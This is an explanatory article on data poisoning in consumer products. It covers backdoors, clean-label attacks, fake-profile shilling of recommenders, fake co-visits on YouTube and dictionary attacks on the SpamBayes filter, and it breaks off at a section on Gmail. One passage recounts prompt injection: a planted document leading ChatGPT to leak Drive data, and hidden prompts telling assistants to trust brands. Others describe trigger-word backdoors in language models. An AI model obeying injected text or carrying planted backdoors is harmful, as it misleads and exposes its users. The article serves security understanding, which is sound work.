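# Data poisoning in consumer products: voice assistants, recommender systems and web-scraped training sets

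## What data poisoning is and how outside data enters consumer products

Data poisoning is the deliberate adding or altering of training data so that the system trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. It is a risk for any product trained on material that strangers supply, which now includes much consumer software. Music apps learn from what people skip, voice assistants from what households ask, and chatbots from billions of web pages. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

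### How a planted example changes a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a model to recognise handwritten digits, someone collects many examples, each pairing an input $x$ (the image) with a label $y$ (the digit it shows). A loss function gives each example a penalty, called the loss, that grows with the model's error on it. Training is a search for the parameter values with the smallest total loss. In practice, the computer repeatedly takes some examples, works out which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss on them, and changes it slightly.

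Now suppose an attacker slips some examples into the pile. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss on one example, $D_c$ for the clean examples and $D_p$ for the planted ones. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) sets the problem up this way, with an attacker who can only add points. The attacker acts in the sum over $D_p$ and nowhere else; the loss function and the training code stay in the developer's hands. That is enough, because the training program receives one mixed list and searches for a single $\theta$ that does well on all of it. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, describe an attacker who smuggles an extra loss into the ordinary training loss.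 The developer's own computers then do the work of minimising it. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the objective, as in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), is a single sum in which each input carries a small change $\delta$, equal to zero for the untouched examples.

A toy case shows what the planted sum can do. Suppose a shop predicts how many stars a customer will give a product, and the model is very crude: one number $\theta$ for everything, with the squared error as its loss. The best $\theta$ is then the average rating. If 900 genuine ratings average 3 stars and an attacker adds 100 ratings of 5 stars, the prediction moves to 3.2. In general, with $m$ the genuine average, $v$ the planted value and $\gamma$ the attacker's share of the data,

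$$\theta = m + \gamma\,(v-m)$$

so the damage grows in proportion to the share, and 100 planted ratings among 9 million genuine ones do next to nothing.

Suppose the model has a second parameter $w$, which it adds to the prediction only when the product's description contains a certain made-up word. No genuine product has this word, and the attacker attaches the 100 five-star ratings to products that do. The best fit is now $\theta = 3$ and $w = 2$, so the model predicts 5 stars for any product with the word, and its other predictions are the same as before the attack. The number of genuine ratings no longer affects the result, because none of them are for products with the word.

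An attacker should expect to need more than a few examples to poison a real model, because training stops short of the exact minimum, developers usually penalise large parameters, and a real signal overlaps with ordinary data. Still, large neural networks have many parameters that can act as $w$. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that such networks can memorise planted examples without doing much worse on clean ones.

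### What attackers aim for

The least targeted attacks aim to degrade the whole product so much that people stop using it. In NIST's example, an attacker sends junk mail containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A spam filter trains on these messages as spam and then starts to throw out genuine mail.

A targeted error affects only a few inputs that the attacker has picked, and the system behaves normally on the rest. For instance, a seller might want a shop's recommender to stop suggesting one rival's kettle while every other recommendation stays sensible. Average accuracy would hardly change.

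A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a sound or a visual pattern. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted a trigger word in training documents, and the language model produced gibberish whenever the word came up. NIST cites work on face recognition that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. The attacker must plant the data and later get the trigger in front of the finished system, but the attack is hard to detect. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, that they lie dormant through normal testing.

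Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared general degradation with a backdoor in a small laboratory experiment. They trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, and separately on 8,000 images of clothing, with 5%, 10% or 20% of the data poisoned. For general degradation, they gave randomly chosen images wrong labels. At 20%, one classifier's accuracy on the digits fell from 90% to 83%, which any developer would notice, while another lost less than a point. For the backdoor, they added a small white square to the corner of some images and relabelled those images as one fixed class. Accuracy on clean digits never fell by more than 1.2 points, but the classifiers assigned between 97% and 100% of the test images with the square to the attacker's class. The classifier that lost less than a point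 from wrong labels was among the most susceptible to the backdoor.

The experiment used simple models and large amounts of poisoned data, so it gives little indication of how much an attacker would need against a commercial product. It does show why a good score on ordinary test data is weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned.

### Labels, rates and counts

Anyone who looked through those training images would have found sevens labeled "zero". In clean-label poisoning, every planted example has a correct label, so a human checker sees nothing wrong. This is a realistic form of attack because attackers often control the example but not the label. NIST cites malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared analysis platform and antivirus engines then label it.

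One poisoning method, feature collision, exploits the model's internal representation of an input, which is the list of numbers the network computes from it before classifying it. For example, an attacker changes the pixels of a cat picture by amounts too small to see, until its representation nearly matches that of a particular dog picture. A person checking the data sees a cat labeled "cat". By training on this example, the model learns to classify inputs with similar representations as cats, including the dog picture.

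Disguising planted examples with correct labels seems to make a backdoor less effective. According to NIST, these clean-label backdoors typically need more planted examples, and *NT-ML* (2025) reports a lower success rate for them than for backdoors with false labels. The gap may be closing, since *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites a 2023 method that did well with very few planted examples.

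Two measurements come up throughout the subject. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, the $\gamma$ of the toy case:

$$\gamma = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_c|+|D_p|}$$

The attack success rate is how often the poisoned system does what the attacker wanted. Khan and Abusaqer measured it by adding the white square to test images from every class except the target and calculating the fraction the model assigned to the target class.

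An attack can look very different as a share of the training data than as a number of examples. One per cent of 8,000 images is 80 images, which an attacker could prepare in an afternoon. One per cent of a single monthly crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many language-model training sets, is more than 21 million pages. But the largest models may not be protected by the size of their training sets. The toy case gives a reason to doubt that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, and ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study in which 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size tested.

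### What poisoning is not

The press also uses "data poisoning" for several attacks that don't change the training data. One difference is that a poisoned model keeps misbehaving even after the attacker's material is gone, because the effect is stored in its parameters. Removing the effect requires retraining or repairing the model, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal without harming normal performance an unsolved problem.

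An attacker can instead craft an input that fools a trained model that has not been poisoned, which NIST calls evasion. Researchers have put stickers on road signs so that a vision system misread them, and have made audio clips that closely resemble an existing recording but that a speech recogniser transcribes as any text the researchers chose. The system works as before once the sticker or clip is removed.

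Prompt injection hides instructions in the text that a language model reads while it works. These models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so the model can treat a sentence in a document as a command. In one experiment that ExecutiveGov recounts, a planted document led ChatGPT to leak personal data from a Google Drive account. What Microsoft named "AI recommendation poisoning" is also prompt injection, despite its name. ITPro reports that Microsoft reviewed 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, hidden in links such as "summarise with AI" buttons. The prompts told the reader's assistant to remember a brand as a trusted source. These were live attempts by ordinary businesses, and their effect varied between assistants. The prompts target the assistant's stored notes about its user, so the effect can continue after the click, but the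 trained model does not change and deleting the note ends the effect.

Planted pages can also work without hidden instructions. Many chatbots use retrieval, meaning they look up pages when someone asks a question and write an answer from what they find. False claims on a page that ranks well can end up in the answer. ExecutiveGov describes research by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, which found popular chatbots citing websites of the pro-Russian Pravda network. A citation is a sign of retrieval, but it doesn't show whether the same pages also shaped the model in training.

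The boundaries are clear in principle, but one web page can cross all of them. A chatbot may retrieve the page today and follow an instruction hidden in it, and the chatbot's successor may be trained on the same page next year. Common Crawl examined 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file in which site owners address AI systems, from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few of them. Those injections are now in an archive that developers use to train models.

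### How outside data gets in

Outside data enters consumer products fastest through behaviour logs and ratings, which record clicks, plays, skips, purchases and stars. Anyone with an account can add to this data, and someone with a thousand accounts can add a lot. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example from Yandex, a model that picks the next song in a personal music stream on smart speakers and learns from logged plays, skips, likes and dislikes. The system groups a listener's events over 15 minutes, passes them to a continuous training process, and sends new parameters to the live service every 10 minutes. The delay between a skip and an updated production model is 45 minutes at the median and 60 at the 99th percentile.

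The advertising system in *TAGR* (2026), which serves live streams on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou to more than 400 million people a day, also trains continually on streaming logs. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a system that moves training onto the machines that answer requests, which cut the delay from over 20 minutes to under a second in tests on production-scale data. At these speeds, any check on an event before the model learns from it has to be automatic.

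Users' speech and feedback are a second source of outside data, and anyone within range of the microphone can add to it. Amazon says in *Alexa, Echo Devices and Your Privacy* that people review "an extremely small sample" of requests, and gives the example of a reviewer who notices that Alexa heard "Boston" when the customer said "Austin". In an interview on its own site, Amazon also describes self-learning, which uses customers' explicit and implicit feedback and needs no manual labels.

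Scientific American's *How Alexa Learns* describes an older technique, self-training, in which a system labels new recordings itself, keeps those where its confidence is in the right range, and trains on them. Because the model checks its own labels, a confident mistake can pass straight into its next version. How long this process takes depends on the company's retraining schedule and, for human-labelled data, on the wait for a reviewer. The counterpart for chatbots is fine-tuning, later training on a smaller, chosen set of data that teaches a model to follow instructions. NIST points out that developers may deliberately gather this data from large numbers of people.

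Companies also buy datasets or take them from volunteers. In Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection, contributors record themselves reading supplied sentences, and a clip enters the dataset once two other users have confirmed that the speaker read the sentence correctly. Mozilla publishes a release every three months, and the clips reach a product only if a developer trains on that release. The vote is a sensible check on quality but a weaker defence against poisoning, because the speaker in a clean-label recording does read the sentence correctly, and because the two confirming accounts may not belong to independent people. Companies that buy data rely on the seller's checks, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets and third-party models fully.

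Scraped web pages are the source open to the most people, since anyone who can publish a page can contribute. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that Common Crawl collected pages from 40.8 million hosts between 2 and 18 June and published them on 22 June. A page collected near the end of that period could therefore go from a stranger's server to the public archive in under a week. Months often pass before a developer starts pretraining, the first and largest training stage of a language model. Before pretraining, an automatic curation pipeline extracts text from the pages, filters it and removes duplicates.

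### Why nobody can check it by hand

Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl contained 2.1 billion pages, 479 million of them at addresses it had never visited before. Checking each new page for ten seconds would occupy about 8,300 people full time until the next crawl a month later. Ten seconds is hardly enough to spot a crude fake, and clean-label fakes are harder to detect.

Continual retraining leaves little time for human review. Recommenders retrain throughout the day because tastes and catalogues change, and a model that waited for a weekly review would be a worse product. The companies above have chosen speed over human judgement. By the time a reviewer looks at a suspicious burst of activity the next morning, the model has already trained on it and made recommendations overnight, and users' clicks and skips on those recommendations have been logged as new training data.

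## Fake ratings and visits in recommender systems, 2002 to 2021

Many online shops and film sites of the early 2000s used collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on the behaviour of people with similar records. Because the method uses only data on who liked an item, not information about the item itself, anyone who can open accounts can invent some of those similar people. Creating fake user profiles to push an item up or down in the recommendations is called a shilling attack, and researchers were already measuring the effects in 2002.

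### How fake users change a prediction

Suppose a site wants to predict how user $u$ will rate item $i$. In the user-based form of collaborative filtering, which dates from 1994, the site finds other users who have rated $i$ and whose past ratings resemble those of $u$, and calculates

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v\in N} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v\in N} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is $u$'s average rating, $N$ is the neighbourhood (the $k$ most similar users who have rated $i$), and $r_{v,i}$ is neighbour $v$'s rating of the item. The difference $r_{v,i}-\bar r_v$ is how far that rating is above or below $v$'s own average, so four stars count for more from someone who usually rates low than from someone who usually rates high. The weight $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity between $u$ and $v$. It is usually the Pearson correlation over the items both have rated, which is 1 when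 their ratings rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions.

In this invented example, Ana has seen films A to D, and the site must decide which of E, F and G to recommend.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | ? | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cal | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
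| Dee | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Each fake user | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | | | 5 | 0.89 |

Before the attack only Ben and Cal count, because the site ignores people with opposite tastes. All the genuine users have an average of exactly 3, which keeps the arithmetic short. Ben put film E two stars above his average and Cal put it one star above, so Ana's predicted rating is

$$3 + \frac{0.8\times 2 + 0.6\times 1}{0.8+0.6} = 4.57$$

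The same calculation gives 3.43 for F and 1.00 for G, and the site recommends E.

The producer of G opens three accounts. The producer cannot see Ana's ratings, but the site displays the average ratings for A to D, which are 3.75, 3.25, 2.75 and 2.25. Each fake user gives those films their averages rounded to a whole star, and gives G five stars. Ana's taste happens to be similar to the crowd's, so the fake users come out more similar to Ana than Ben is. If the site uses three neighbours, the fake users replace Ben and Cal in the calculation for G. Each fake user rated G 1.6 stars above their own average of 3.4, so the prediction becomes 4.60 and G moves from last place to first. One fake account would have produced 2.40, and two would have produced 3.49, which is enough to pass F. The predictions for E and F stay the same because the fake users did not rate them.

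Practical recommender systems are harder to fool than this because they scale down the similarity of users who have few ratings in common, as Lam and Riedl (2004) point out in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. In the version they tested, two users with four rated films in common would keep only 4/50 of their similarity score, so a fake user needs a long profile to compete with genuine neighbours.

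The other common form is item-based. Here the site compares items by their patterns of ratings across all users, and predicts from the customer's own ratings of similar items:

$$p_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_{j} s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_{j} |s_{i,j}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the items most similar to $i$ that $u$ has rated, and $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity between two items. This is harder to attack. The producer of G cannot change Ana's own ratings, and can add only a few entries to each film's long list of genuine ones.

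### A prank at Amazon and the first experiments

The best-known early case involved visits to a live site rather than ratings. On Friday 6 December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American television evangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for gay men among the things that shoppers for the book had also shopped for. Amazon removed the link the same day, according to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which carried a report from the technology news site CNET. Amazon's spokeswoman said an investigation had found the pairing was "not that of hundreds of customers going to the same items".

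People usually retell this as a prank by a group who deliberately visited the two pages together. Coverage from the time supports part of that account. Amazon ruled out ordinary shopping, but the reports do not say who was responsible, how they did it or how many visits it took. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* blamed "hackers" and concluded that someone had tampered with the recommendations. In *Amazon doctors recommendations* (2002), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, one user guessed that people were trying to seed the recommendations. Amazon added to the confusion by showing joke suggestions that week, such as clean underwear for "customers who wear clothes".

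Lam and Riedl mention at least two occasions when Amazon found people abusing its recommenders. They also mention eBay users who bought good feedback to improve their reputations, and Sony Pictures' admission in 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from critics who did not exist.

Formal study began at about the same time. In 2005 Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, credited Michael O'Mahony and colleagues with the pioneering work. O'Mahony's group built a mathematical model of how user-based filtering responds to fake profiles and checked it against experiments. They also distinguished an attack's effect on the quality of the system's predictions as a whole (robustness) from its effect on the rating predicted for the attacked item (stability). An attack can change that item's predicted rating a great deal with almost no effect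 on overall quality, as in Ana's case. Their early model assumed that fake profiles matched real ones in every respect except the target item, which Burke and colleagues thought unrealistic. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed with little knowledge of the ratings.

Lam and Riedl belonged to the University of Minnesota group that ran the film recommender MovieLens, and could test attacks on a copy of its data, which held 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, from unreleased and obscure ones to long-standing favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who rated every film on the site. These users gave the targets the highest possible rating to promote them or the lowest to demote them. In MovieLens's logs, half of all browsing sessions ended within the first 40 recommendations, so Lam and Riedl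 counted how many target films appeared in each user's top 40.

Before the attack, the user-based system put an average of 0.57 target films there. Adding 100 fake users whose other ratings were close to each film's average raised that number by 1,918%, to about 11 or 12 of the 22. The same attack raised the item-based system's average only from 0.24 to about 0.5.

The 100 fake users in this experiment were 1.3% of the accounts, but they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings because each of them rated all 3,404 films. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily catch them by looking for users with implausibly many ratings. The operator would not notice a fall in accuracy, however, because the average prediction error, on a scale of one to five stars, never grew by more than 0.023.

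They also found that in the user-based system, the fewer ratings a film had, the more an attack could raise its place in the recommendations. This makes new products, which sellers most want to promote, the easiest to push. They cite an experiment in which people shifted their own ratings towards the prediction the site displayed. If that happens after an attack, some of the false opinion ends up in genuine users' ratings, and deleting the fake accounts would not remove it.

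### What the attacker has to know

In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues proposed judging attacks by two costs. The knowledge cost is the effort of learning about the site and its users, and the execution cost is the effort of entering the profiles and ratings. Most attacks of the period differ only in how the fake user rates items other than the target.

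| Attack | Ratings of other items | What the attacker must know | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the site's overall average | One number, which an outsider can estimate | Very long profiles that ignore each item's reputation |
| Average | Close to each item's own average | The average of every item the profile rates | Little in any one profile, if it is short |
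| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few best-sellers, the rest random | Which products are popular | Random ratings, and the same best-sellers in every profile |
| Segment | Top marks for one audience's favourites, bottom marks for the rest | What that audience likes | Nothing but extreme ratings |

The random attack requires almost no knowledge, but it usually has to rate every item to have much effect. In Lam and Riedl's test, 100 random profiles raised the target films' predicted ratings by 0.83 stars on the user-based system, while 25 average profiles raised them by 1.03. The average attack also requires each item's average rating, which many sites display beside the product. Mobasher and colleagues found that it still works when each fake user rates only a small subset of the items, which reduces the knowledge and effort required and makes the profiles look more like those of ordinary customers.

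The bandwagon attack replaces site data with a best-seller list, which anyone can look up. A few best-sellers collect most of the ratings on any site, so a fake user who rates the current ones highly shares opinions with many real users. In an example from Mobasher and colleagues, an author gives top marks to both *The Da Vinci Code* and the author's own book. The attack does nearly as well as the average attack against user-based filtering.

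None of these three does much against item-based filtering, so attackers developed the segment attack, which makes the target look similar to a handful of items that a particular audience loves. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues tested it in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, using a public MovieLens set of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They targeted people who had given four or five stars to at least three of five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Ten fake profiles, equal to about 1% of the users, raised the item-based system's predictions for the pushed film by about 0.6 stars among those horror fans. The average over all users was unremarkable. This suits a seller, since horror fans are the people likely to buy the film, but an operator who watches only site-wide figures could miss the attack.

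Williams and colleagues used the most effective profile length for each combination of attack and algorithm, so their figures show what a well-tuned attack can do. They also tested a model that grouped users into 30 overlapping clusters and predicted from the clusters instead of from individual profiles. It resisted small attacks better than either standard method.

### Calculating the best fake ratings

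The ratings in all these profiles came from rules of thumb. By the mid-2010s an attacker with enough information could compute them instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, did this for matrix factorisation, a family of methods that had become popular because it copes well with sparse ratings.

Matrix factorisation gives every user $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and every item $j$ a list $v_j$ of the same length. The predicted rating is their product $u_i^\top v_j$, so one position in the lists might come to stand for, say, how much a user likes comedies and how comic a film is. Training finds the lists that best reproduce the known ratings. With fake users in the data, the sum that training minimises becomes

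$$\sum_{\text{genuine}} (M_{ij}-u_i^\top v_j)^2 + \sum_{\text{fake}} (\tilde M_{ij}-\tilde u_i^\top v_j)^2 + \text{penalties on large values}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is a genuine rating, $\tilde M_{ij}$ a fake one and $\tilde u_i$ a fake user's list. Genuine and fake users have separate lists but share the item lists $v_j$, and the attack travels through those.

Li and colleagues assume the attacker can add a fixed number of fake users, each rating at most $B$ items within the site's scale. The procedure starts with random items and ratings, trains the recommender on the genuine and fake data together, and estimates how a small change in each fake rating would affect the attacker's objective. It then shifts each fake rating slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, moves any rating outside the scale back to the nearest limit, and repeats until the ratings settle.

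The estimate is the difficult part, because a fake rating affects predictions only by way of a whole training run. Li and colleagues used equations that must hold at the end of training, which show approximately how an item's list responds to one fake rating:

$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \tilde M_{ij}} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{\text{raters } r \text{ of } j} u_r u_r^\top\Big)^{-1} \tilde u_i$$

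Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large values. The sum grows with every person who has rated item $j$, and the formula takes its inverse, so each fake rating moves an item less when many people have rated it. This agrees with Lam and Riedl's observation about new and obscure films, which concerned a quite different algorithm.

The attacker's goal is a separate part of the calculation and can be to spoil predictions in general, to raise or lower chosen items, or to raise an item while changing other predictions as little as possible, so that the operator has less to notice. Another version adds random noise to the search so that the fake users' ratings resemble those of normal users. Li and colleagues tested these methods in the laboratory on real rating data, with complete knowledge of the algorithm and its settings.

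Others applied the same approach to other kinds of recommender. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked systems that treat users and items as points in a network. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) presented another attack on matrix factorisation, this one aimed at the ranked list a customer sees instead of predicted ratings. The attack first identifies the genuine users with the most influence over recommendations of the target item, and it outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's tests.

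### Fake visits

Much of the data behind recommendations on shopping and video sites comes from browsing. Features such as "People who viewed this also viewed" need no ratings and often no account. The 2002 prank exploited this type of feature, and *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) was the first systematic study of how to manipulate it.

These recommenders keep a count $w_i$ of the visits to each item and a count $w_{ij}$ of how often someone visited both $i$ and $j$, for example by watching one video after the other in the same browser session. The similarity of two items is

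$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)}$$

and the page for item $i$ shows the items with the highest similarity to it. According to the companies' own publications, YouTube used $f = w_i w_j$ and Amazon used $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$. Dividing by popularity keeps the most famous items off every page, but it also favours obscure ones. Take a video with 10,000 views. Another genuine video with 50,000 views shares 500 visits with it, which under YouTube's formula gives a score of one in a million. An attacker's video with only 1,000 views and 100 fake shared visits scores ten times as much. YouTube left out videos whose view count fell below a threshold, so an attacker has to get past that first.

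The attack uses a script that visits the target item together with chosen popular items, which Yang and colleagues call anchors, so that the target appears on the anchors' pages. The attacker can fake only a limited number of visits and must decide how to divide them among the anchors. Some anchors need fewer shared visits before the target appears in their recommendation lists, and some bring a larger audience. Each fake visit also adds to the target's own view count, which lowers its similarity to all the other anchors. Yang and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem and solved it for attackers with three levels of knowledge. The best informed had the site's full visit counts, perhaps from an insider. The next could see recommendation lists and public view counts, as on YouTube, and the least informed could see only the lists, as on eBay and Amazon.

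The researchers tested the attack on simulated data and then on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and reported that all five services were vulnerable. On YouTube, they used one moderately powerful computer to promote 20 videos within three weeks. On average, each target reached the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. That figure counts views of the anchor videos, not people who noticed the recommended video or clicked on it. Still, a test on a working product is much stronger evidence than experiments on MovieLens data, and this attack needed no fake ratings.

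Yang and colleagues suggested showing a range instead of the exact number of views, so that an attacker cannot calculate how many visits each anchor requires. In their tests, which used only simulated data, this reduced the attack's effect considerably.

### Deep recommenders

By the end of the decade, companies were replacing these methods with neural networks. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), by Huang, Mu and colleagues, was the first systematic study of how to poison them. It tested attacks on three public datasets, two from MovieLens and one from the music site Last.fm. When fake users amounted to 5% of the smaller MovieLens set (about 47 accounts), the system recommended randomly chosen target films to about 5.5 times as many genuine users as before. The attacker in this test did not know the target network's architecture, but fake profiles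 made for one network also worked on another.

The increase may be smaller in practice than the multiple suggests, because a random film starts out on few people's lists. Huang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the operator uses a classifier to detect fake users and delete them before training. It worked well against older attacks but passed about 30% of the fake users from their own attack as normal. An attacker facing this check would therefore need about three times as many accounts to keep the same number in the data.

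### What these tests leave out

Apart from Yang and colleagues' work, the experiments above ran on copies of public datasets, where researchers can add as many fake users as they want. Real platforms try to stop people from opening accounts in bulk. They may ask visitors to prove they are human, block addresses that send too many requests or limit how fast new accounts can rate things. Mobasher and colleagues had such rating limits in mind when they argued that short profiles matter. The experiments on copied datasets provide little evidence of how many fake users would get past these checks.

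Dataset size is a related problem, because the same share of fake users means far more accounts on a large service. An attacker promoting one new product may need a smaller share, because the fake users mainly have to outweigh the few people who have already rated it. But a test with 943 users doesn't show how many accounts that would take on a large site.

A third doubt is whether attackers can get the data they need. Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, object that most published attacks assume the attacker has the full table of who rated what, which in practice nobody outside the company has. An outsider would have to collect the ratings from the site's public pages, and sites try to block automated collection. Aiolli and colleagues simulated such an attacker against a nearest-neighbour recommender. The collected pages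 were enough to reconstruct up to 65% of the neighbourhoods on a mid-sized dataset and up to 90% on a small one. The standard shilling attacks built on this information still usually failed, though some worked on the smaller datasets.

Li and colleagues justify assuming a well-informed attacker by citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defence that depends on a secret algorithm fails as soon as an insider reveals it, so the worst case is the right one to measure. This is a good reason to design defences against such an attacker, but a weaker reason to think that such attacks are common. Aiolli and colleagues' results are more useful for judging how common they are.

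Other researchers tried to attack recommender systems without knowing how they worked. Huang and colleagues' profiles worked on a network whose design they treated as unknown, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Reverse Attack*, developed attacks on collaborative filtering without access to its workings. The best evidence on whether such attacks work remains the 2017 test of fake visits, in which the attacker was an outsider with no access to the algorithm. That test covers only those services as they were at the time, and Yang and colleagues noted that sites also use information other than shared visits to choose what they show.

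*Attacking Recommender Systems* (Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre, 2007) proposed weighing an attacker's gain against the financial cost of inserting the ratings, as a dishonest seller would. Few of the other studies do this. The cost depends heavily on whether the attacker has to build accounts or can hire people who already have them. Resnick and Sami (2008) describe a side market around Digg, a site where users voted on news articles, in which publishers could pay some users to rate their articles highly. Checks against automated accounts don't catch real people with real account histories who sell their votes. The trade in paid reviews works the same way, and language models can now run fake users that pass more easily for people.

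It is hard to say how often people used shilling attacks on real recommenders in these years. The survey *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (2024) states that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay suffer from fraudulent ratings daily. Among the works it cites for this is Lam and Riedl's paper, which reports only at least two episodes at Amazon and a continuing problem with bought feedback on eBay. Lam and Riedl also searched hard for shilling on their own site, MovieLens, after a long-standing user became convinced that people were promoting new films this way, but found no evidence of it. However, their experiments suggested that a careful attack might not show up in the usual accuracy figures, and they acknowledged that MovieLens could already have been under attack without their knowing.

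## Spam filters and chatbots that learn from their users, 2008 to 2026

Like a recommender, a spam filter learns from its users. It trains on the messages they mark as junk, and spammers can send it as many messages as they like. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to make SpamBayes, a free filter downloaded more than 700,000 times, throw away legitimate mail.

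### How a word-counting filter learns

SpamBayes splits each message into words and gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score of a word $w$ is

$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages in the training mail that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word that has turned up in only a few messages is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a preset value $x$:

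$$f(w)=\frac{a\,x+n\,P(w)}{a+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training messages containing the word and $a$ sets the strength of the pull. The filter scores a new message by combining the scores of at most 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels a message legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it falls in between.

A dictionary attack sends a spam filter junk mail full of everyday words. NIST uses it as an example of an attack that degrades a whole product. It is a clean-label attack because the messages really are spam. Each time the filter trains on one, it treats every word in the message as slightly stronger evidence of spam.

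Adding spam that contains the whole dictionary changes the scores of rare words most, because, as with obscure films in recommenders, there is little genuine data to outweigh. Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam, and "meeting" appears in 500 of the legitimate messages and 50 of the spam. Its raw spam score is 0.09. If an attacker adds 101 of these dictionary messages, the score rises to 0.23, which still points to legitimate mail. "Trellis" appears in five legitimate messages and no spam, so the same attack raises its raw score from 0 to 0.95. A gardener's email about a trellis now contains strong evidence of spam, since the filter looks for words with extreme scores.

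### Blocking mail with 1% of the messages

Nelson and colleagues ran the attack in the laboratory on a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around real emails from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on unseen messages. The simulated attacker could write the body of an email but had little control over its headers, and every planted message went into training labeled as spam.

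One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 planted messages, about 1% of the training mail, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues judged that most people would gain nothing from a filter with that error rate.

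The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so an operator who counted words instead of messages would have noticed them.

A focused attack is harder to detect. For example, a contractor who wants a customer never to see a rival's bid could send the customer junk mail containing the rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. They also tested each message's effect on the filter before training on it. This caught every dictionary email but missed the focused ones, because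 they harm only a message that has not yet arrived.

### False reports to Gmail

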